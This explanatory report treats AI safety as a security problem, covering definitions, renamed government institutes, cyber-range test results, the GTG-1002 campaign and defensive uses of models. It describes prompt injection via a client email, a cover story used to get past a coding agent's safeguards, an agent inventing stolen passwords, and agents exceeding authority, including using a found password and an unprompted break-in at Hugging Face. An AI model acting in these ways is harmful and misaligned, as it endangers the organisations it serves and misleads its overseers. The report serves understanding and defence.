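# AI safety as a security problem: models that serve attackers and defenders, agents as an attack surface, and the controls organisations adopt

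## What safety and security mean, and how they came together in AI

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Computer security, or cybersecurity, is the older field that protects computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, sabotage or take control of them. The two fields developed with different researchers, funders and methods, but they now overlap so much that governments and companies often treat AI safety as a branch of security.

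AI safety and security overlap because of what AI systems can now do. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) can find flaws in software and use them to break in, and defenders can use the same skill to repair the flaws. Companies also run these models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or company software. An agent with access to a firm's email and files is useful to the firm and to anyone who hijacks it, and some agents have done things that nobody authorised. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

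### Two ways to draw the line

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety means protecting the outside world from the system, while security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders, who might corrupt its training data, extract secrets from it or trick it into misbehaving. For example, safety requires that a self-driving car not hit pedestrians and that a chatbot not mislead the people who rely on it. Other industries made this distinction long ago. In the nuclear field, states negotiated separately over safety (preventing accidents) and security (stopping people who want to cause harm), and the two areas also developed different laws and practices for sharing information.

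*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its property of withstanding intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. Noise and an attacker may alter the message in the same way, but they require different defences. The sender can guard against noise with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which will almost certainly stop matching if noise alters the message. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who changes the message on purpose, because they can compute a new one for the altered version. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

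The same thing happens with AI. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant with access to company email and the shared drive to send a client the latest price list, and the assistant attaches a spreadsheet of salaries by mistake. This is a safety failure on either definition. Suppose instead that the client's own email contains a line telling the assistant to attach the salary spreadsheet to its reply, and the assistant obeys. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an agent reads and the agent treats the text as an instruction. It is a security failure because an adversary caused it, and it is still a safety failure because the salaries were disclosed. Qi and colleagues describe this chain, in which a security breach leads to a safety harm, and conclude that security is often a precondition of safety.

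The two leaks call for different threat models. A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what means, and what must be protected. For the accidental leak, the company can run the assistant on thousands of ordinary requests and count the wrong attachments. If it picks the wrong file once in 10,000 requests, and staff make 1,000 requests a day, the company should expect a leak about every ten days and can decide whether that is acceptable. This estimate doesn't apply to the deliberate leak, because an outsider who has found a wording that works will send it every time. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls the conditions leading to it can trigger at will. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case, while safety engineers can often work with probabilities, though that method also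 works less well for rare and severe accidents.

Some precautions work against both leaks. If the assistant cannot open the salary spreadsheet, it cannot attach the file by mistake or be tricked into revealing it.

The two definitions agree about the assistant but disagree about misuse. If a criminal asks a model to write malicious software, and it complies because nobody trained it to refuse, the harm is intentional, so the test of intent makes it a matter of security. But Lin and colleagues' formal definition of security requires an attack on the model's data, algorithms or operations, and here the model worked as built. Under Qi and colleagues' definition, it is a matter of safety because the harm affects the outside world. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often falls at the intersection of the two fields. Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues mention casual users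 who give a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

Which outlook a person starts from affects what they think is worth fixing. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Critics of research on jailbreaks used to object that a jailbroken model's bomb-making advice was too naive to help anyone, so that no real hazard followed. Qi and colleagues answered that the refusal is a property the system is supposed to have, and that its failure under attack is a security failure whatever the model then produces. They also expected the hazards behind the refusals to grow. In cybersecurity they have grown. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used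 advanced agents in real operations. (Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI developers support, so he is not a disinterested witness, though this is hardly a flattering thing for the industry to report.)

Qi and colleagues also defend safety training, arguing that it may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm even though a determined attacker can get round it.

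### From accidents to adversaries

Early technical work on AI safety was mostly about accidents. Lin and colleagues cite the example of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The problems it covered included side effects (a system damages something not mentioned in its task), safe exploration (a system tries new behaviour without causing a disaster) and the oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check. The paper described security as a closely related but distinct field. Older safety work, prominent from the mid-2000s, was about whether people could keep control of hypothetical future systems with superhuman abilities. It also focused on danger from the system itself and rarely dealt with hackers.

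In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, examined how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. It grouped the threats into those to digital, physical and political security.

Funders continued to treat the subjects separately. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on securing systems against adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against attempts to deceive AI. Researchers disagreed about which field contained the other. Qi and colleagues cite safety researchers who classed many security problems as AI safety, and a definition from the security field that made AI safety part of AI security. By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted malicious use, including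 cyberattacks and disinformation, among the risks that AI safety must address.

Governments then renamed their institutions. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are consistent only if the institute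 had never done much work on bias or speech. The clearest addition was a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) further justified the name by saying that it matched what the public expected of such a body. He explained that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. So in British official usage, "security" still covered harm done by an AI system with no attacker behind it.

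The American government had different reasons. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government and would sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would examine foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and represent the US abroad against regulation it considered burdensome. It would also test models for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Although the British government wanted to concentrate on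 the gravest dangers and the American government wanted less regulation, they chose much the same short list of things to test for. Whether that list covers everything that "safety" used to cover is disputed.

The American body has since changed its name again. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely cause is a presidential order of September 2026, which told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre's stated tasks are almost the same as in June 2025. NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, lists them on its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards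 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in nearly identical words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The four roles of an AI system

The words "safety" and "security" are now used so loosely that it is often clearer to ask what role the AI system plays in a given incident. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguishes three roles: a tool of attack, a tool of defence, and the target of an attack. One system can play several roles at once. For example, a model that a company uses to watch its network for intruders is a tool of defence, but it also becomes a target if an intruder learns how to mislead it.

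AI's role as a target is newer than the other two. The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. The benefits of connecting were easy to measure and demonstrate, while security was hard to quantify and tended to come second. Generative AI systems add a difficulty that the early internet did not have, because they come with no clear guarantees about their behaviour and even experts cannot always predict or explain what they will do.

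That last point leads to a fourth role, the AI system as an unauthorised actor, which the events of 2026 have made hard to leave out. After a series of reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, a security analysis has to cover what the system itself might do, as well as who is using it and who is attacking it. Lin and colleagues break a security problem down into an asset (something of value), an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. When an agent goes beyond its authority, there is still an asset and a vulnerability, and the agent itself takes the place of the adversary. By their definitions this is a safety problem, because they class misaligned objectives as a matter of safety. But whoever owns the computers that the agent has entered has had a break-in, and has to find out what the agent touched and shut it out, much as with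 a human intruder.

| Role of the AI system | Who intends the harm | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool of attack | The person using the system | A criminal has a model search a company's software for flaws |
| Tool of defence | An attacker, whom the system helps to stop | The company has a model search the same software first and repairs what it finds |
| Target of attack | Someone who tampers with the system | An outsider's email tricks the company's assistant into sending out a file |
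| Unauthorised actor | Possibly nobody | The assistant gets stuck on a task and uses a colleague's password that it has come across |

The criminal and the company in the first two rows use the same skill. Meserole calls the cyber capabilities of general-purpose models inherently dual-use, meaning they serve both attack and defence.

### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a program may fail to check who is asking for a record, or an administrator may have left a factory password in place. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The distinction matters for judging AI models because some flaws are very hard to exploit, so a model that exploits a flaw has done more than one that only points it out.

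A patch is a repair to software, usually from its maker. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a patch. Once a patch exists, users still have to install it, which may take weeks at a hospital that cannot easily switch off its machines. The patch window is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of a patch on affected systems. During that time, anyone with an exploit may be able to break into those systems.

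Getting in is usually only the beginning. Meserole lists reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data exfiltration as parts of an attack, and a slightly finer division has six stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder learns which machines the organisation has, what software they run and who works there.
2. Entry: the intruder gets a first foothold, for example through a vulnerability in a public website or an employee who gives away a password.
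3. Stealing credentials: from that foothold the intruder collects passwords, keys or other proofs of identity, and can then pass for a legitimate user.
4. Gaining privileges: an ordinary account can do little, so the intruder looks for a way to an administrator's powers.
5. Moving between machines (lateral movement): the first computer seldom holds what the intruder came for, and each new one may hold further credentials.
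6. Reaching the objective: the intruder copies data out, which is exfiltration, or encrypts it for ransom, or shuts something down.

The third, fourth and fifth stages tend to repeat until the intruder reaches the right machine with sufficient privileges. The National Academies describe this as an unequal contest, because the attacker needs only one vulnerability that works, while the defender has to cover every asset, entry point and stage. But the stages also help the defender, who may notice any of the steps that an intruder still has to take after getting in undetected.

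AISI has built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network where AI models can attempt most of this sequence without doing harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate groups of accounts and machines for its corporate, management and research sides. The model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no credentials for the company's systems and no instructions on how to attack them. It must gain administrator control of the Windows machines on the research side and prove it by recovering a stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, with their safeguards switched off and no human defenders monitoring the network.

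The sequence turned out shorter than AISI had planned. The models should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything further in. But AISI had misconfigured a router in the range, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach the protected services directly. This misconfiguration was itself a vulnerability in the sense above, and the test's designers had not known about it.

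## Models as attackers: test results and recorded attacks

Researchers use tests and records of real attacks to judge how well AI models can attack computers. The tests use systems built or chosen for the purpose, while the real attacks were carried out by criminals and states with a model's help. The tests are much better documented. AISI, for example, publishes success counts, costs and the faults in its own set-ups. Most accounts of real attacks come from a company that investigated the break-in or made the model, and outsiders can rarely check them.

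### Puzzles, exploits and networks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Marking is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI's challenges range from non-expert to expert level, and no model could complete the expert ones before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But a CTF tests a skill in isolation, and the model knows there is a weakness to find.

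Exploit-writing benchmarks are closer to real work, because the tester supplies real vulnerabilities and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the machine. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

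A model may do well on an old flaw because its training data included someone else's exploit for it. OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, which makes this less likely. Its September 2026 flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 39%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11% with a budget of nearly twice as many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. These are OpenAI's figures, as reported on the blog of the software company Anaconda. The security company Forescout tested whether inexperienced attackers could get working exploits from AI agents. Every model it tested completed two vulnerability research tasks, and half wrote a simple exploit unaided, but only two managed one in a more complex scenario.

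Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can combine these skills. The model has to choose a plan, apply what it learns on one machine to the next, and recover when something fails.

### Long chains and cheap retries

A range is harder than a puzzle because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot retry. It will complete 32 steps only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If its reliability rises to 99% per step, it will complete them 72% of the time. That gain of four percentage points per step would hardly show on a puzzle benchmark, but it nearly quadruples the chance of completing a long attack. This is one reason a model can fail a range that its successor solves a few months later.

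If the model can notice that a step has failed and try once more at the same 95%, its chance of finishing all 32 steps rises from 19% to about 92%, because it gets stuck on only one step in 400. An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. Without such retries, ten attempts at 19% each give an 88% chance of at least one success. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 NCSC estimate of about £65 for a full attempt on a simulated company network, so ten would cost about £650.

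These calculations assume that failures are random and that failing carries no risk for the attacker. But a model that lacks a skill needed for one step will fail at that step every time, however many attempts the attacker pays for. In a real network, a failed attempt may also alert defenders.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and its designers deliberately included a route that an attacker can follow to the end. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

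In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with a higher one.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development), which finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If all 32 steps were equally hard, which they are not, three successes in ten would imply about 96% reliability per step, and six in ten about 98%. So a small improvement at each step may have been enough to double the success rate, without a new product launch.

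The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The April version had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

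By July an open-weight model could do some of this too. In the test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The test has the same 20-hour estimate and is evidently The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The range was an easy target in some ways. It had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

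### Doubling times

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The tasks are self-contained, like CTFs. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

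In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it could not yet tell whether their results marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

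The estimates rest on few models and few long tasks. Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks can't show the limit of its ability. AISI restricts models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without that cap the models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

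Other researchers have found similar rates. The safety firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, by AISI's calculation. These groups used different tasks, so their rough agreement is better evidence of rapid growth than any single estimate.

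### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route, and its security controls are stronger, so nobody knew in advance whether there was a way through. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI expected the range to last for some time, but two models solved it the first time they were tested on it.

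AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost per solve |
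| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
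| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that figure, though it is a third of the median. Some coverage also contrasted the model's five hours with AISI's five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

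How the models got through may matter more than the count. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools as needed. They drew on cryptography, operating system internals and the analysis of network protocols (the rules computers use to exchange data). AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could make considerable progress by recognising a known weakness and applying a known technique.

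Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

- With the safeguards off, the results don't describe what a member of the public would get from the models.
- No AI stood in for the missing human defenders, though the machines had automated protection.
- The misconfigured router put the models in what AISI calls a position of "assumed compromise", as if an earlier intruder had already got a foothold.
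- A set of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, was off because it worked badly inside simulated machines.
- The software's patches dated from before September 2026, so they were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Other features could have made the test either easier or harder than a real attack. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. It had no real users who might click on a bad link, and no forgotten old machines. The models therefore had less to search through, but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit. Their goal was also narrow, since they did not have to steal or damage anything once they had recovered the scrambled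 password.

The lack of internet access and human guidance held the models back, and AISI expects that a better supporting program or a bigger budget would have improved their results. It therefore treats the outcome as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI also thinks the result supports the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. The unintended starting position weakens the result most, because it removed the step that the outward-facing machines were there to test. AISI plans to run the next version from two separate starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

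In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the test as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

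### Real products and a persistent weakness

Irregular, a company that tests models on offensive security tasks, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber benchmark, which has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each challenge sets an objective that the tester can verify, with no planted flaw or prescribed route. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

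| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so people's predictions of difficulty seem to be a poor guide to how well a model will do, though the zeros in the last row are still informative.

Astra found several zero-days during this work. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it and read its data. Another let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines whatever a web page runs, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the browser in normal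 use. Irregular is reporting all the vulnerabilities to those responsible for fixing them.

On a separate set of long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol. Irregular also gave both models 22 narrower challenges in network attack, vulnerability research and evasion (avoiding detection). Astra succeeded every time in network attack and vulnerability research, but scored 52% in evasion, where Sol scored 51%. Astra never solved two of the challenges, and both must have been evasion tests because it had perfect scores in the other subjects.

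The newer model was much better at breaking in but no better at hiding. Irregular also reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The Zero Energy results need not contradict this. AISI calls that network hardened, but it lacked some standard Windows protections and recent patches, and the models tested on it started inside. Together, the two findings suggest that Astra's limit lies somewhere between a well-designed network with a few gaps and a target with none. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the assessment and thanks the company in it, which is a reason for some caution about the tone but hardly explains the unflattering numbers on evasion.

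### GTG-1002

In most documented misuse until 2025, attackers used language models to help with tasks such as writing phishing messages, writing malicious code and translating. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign it called GTG-1002, in which a model did most of the hands-on work. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

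Anthropic had detected the campaign that September. The operators built a system around the company's coding agent and falsely told the agent that it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then carried out most stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data, and documented its activity. The operators targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

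The agent also overstated its findings and reported results it had invented, including passwords, so the operators had to check its work by hand. This unreliability is one of the main obstacles to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside analysts questioned how much was new. They stressed that the attackers' tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and said the new elements were the coordination and the volume. Woodward and Rogoyski are also sceptical of AI developers' announcements in general, arguing that companies under pressure to raise enormous sums have a motive to advertise how dangerous their products are.

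Some parts of Anthropic's account deserve more confidence than others. The company ran the model, so it was in a good position to see what the operators asked for and what the agent did. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the agent's share of the work. It doesn't measure the importance of that work, since a few human decisions may determine which targets to pursue and what to take. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but that is a judgement about who was behind the accounts. The Chinese government has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

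### Attacks in 2026

On 2 September 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks said it had responded to an incident in which a human attacker used frontier AI to breach a company's network autonomously in under ten hours. It estimated that several people would have needed around two weeks. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports this but names neither the victim nor the model. An incident responder can establish that a breach happened by examining the affected machines, but it is harder to establish how much the AI did without direction. The two-week figure is a judgement about a hypothetical attack.

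Microsoft described EvilTokens, a platform that charged other criminals for help with email phishing. Its makers had little programming skill and used AI to build it. In six months it affected 10,000 organisations in 120 countries, far more than GTG-1002 did. Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September 2026. The case shows AI enabling people to run a criminal business that they could not previously have built, though no model broke into anything by itself. Microsoft also reported on 1 October that attackers who use AI have cut from days to minutes the time they need to find login details, move deeper into a network and steal data.

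On 21 October security firms disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They had found the flaws with the help of AI. Cloudflare, which protects websites, then observed hacking attempts surge into the millions. The Straits Times notes that nobody has established whether the attackers used AI. The number of attempts does not show that they did, because simple scripts can also make millions. The case differs from the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out without anyone directing them to attack that company.

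In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began when an attacker exploited a public-facing application, sent phishing messages, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Attackers were using all four methods long before they had capable models.

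The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware involving AI-powered malware will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The intelligence agency also names China as the state best placed to use AI in such operations. Its forecast goes beyond the attacks it has recorded and should not be counted among them.

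### From a test result to a real break-in

Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch brought no catastrophe, according to a review of the evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because an attacker faces several obstacles that AISI's ranges leave out.

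An attacker first needs a model that will cooperate. AISI tested with safeguards off, but most users of closed models face them. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight requests would give about an even chance that at least one did. But a long attack needs many answers, and a provider that monitors whole accounts can close an account after the first few attempts. The GTG-1002 operators got past the model's safeguards with a cover story. Attackers who run an open-weight model have no provider monitoring them, though such models trail the frontier by some months.

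Then the attacker has to get into the network, a step that The Last Ones and, by accident, Zero Energy largely skipped. This may be easier than it sounds. When the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten frontier models, all ten broke into its test system, which Ensign called "trivial". At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. Ensign published those results in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra's perfect score on Irregular's network attack challenges suggests that models no longer fail as reliably at the later stages.

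Detection is a stronger barrier, given how little Astra improved at evasion. The NCSC observed in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to spot, and models also tend to fall for decoys. But a fast attacker doesn't need to stay hidden for long. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers, who write that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any team watching the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an intrusion that began on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning, before an organisation that doesn't check its alerts until Monday had noticed it.

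The attacker also has to know whether the model's results are real. A cyber range checks this automatically, because the recovered password is either right or wrong, but a live operation has no such check. Early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 on the defending side had the same difficulty, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people still had to be involved. These users also found the models increasingly able to combine flaws that look minor on their own into a workable attack, which is a problem for any organisation that repairs only its most serious flaws.

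These barriers are lower in some organisations than in others. Many organisations have no security team on watch at night, and many have unpatched machines or default passwords. The campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed all exploited ordinary weaknesses like these. A model that can't defeat a fully hardened target can still be used against thousands of less protected ones, and each attempt costs too little to limit the number much. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could already compromise some British company networks on their own.

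## Models as defenders: finding, fixing and detecting

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws before attackers do. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and the people who run the software install the fix. Models have made some of these steps much faster but have hardly changed others.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Max Justicz, a startup's chief technology officer who looks for security flaws as a hobby, gave an OpenAI model some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as serious. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that two hours later the model produced a way to take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system.

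Models have sped up the discovery of flaws more than any other step. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan described using only OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. But o3 was unreliable. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, it found another kernel flaw, which Heelan already knew about, in only 8 of 100 runs. Models now also build tools that search for flaws. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used a model to set up a fuzzing lab, which feeds programs odd inputs to see what makes them fail. This took less than a day, and the firm estimates that it would take at least several weeks by hand, according to OpenAI.

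At this point, someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real. Models can do this with little effort for memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it. A crash or an automatic checker reveals such flaws, as Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* But a missing permission check causes no crash, and recognising one requires knowing who should be able to see a given record. Automatic confirmation can also go wrong. In an early run of an OpenAI scan, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them relied on a different flaw from the one the agent was meant to test. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI then added an independent check.

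The finder then reports the flaw to the software's maker or, for open-source software, to its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the code. Finders commonly allow 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. A model can draft the report, and OpenAI's Codex Security tool can also sort and check reports an organisation has already received, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*. The maintainers still have to decide whether to believe the report, check whether someone else has already sent it, and judge how urgent it is.

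Models can also draft the repair. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes how OpenAI gave its model the relevant Linux source code and told it to follow the practices of nearby code and look for variants of the same flaw. A maintainer then has to judge whether the patch removes the cause or only blocks one exploit, and whether it breaks something users rely on. Models can write and run tests for this, but someone must still decide whether the tests cover enough of the ways people use the software.

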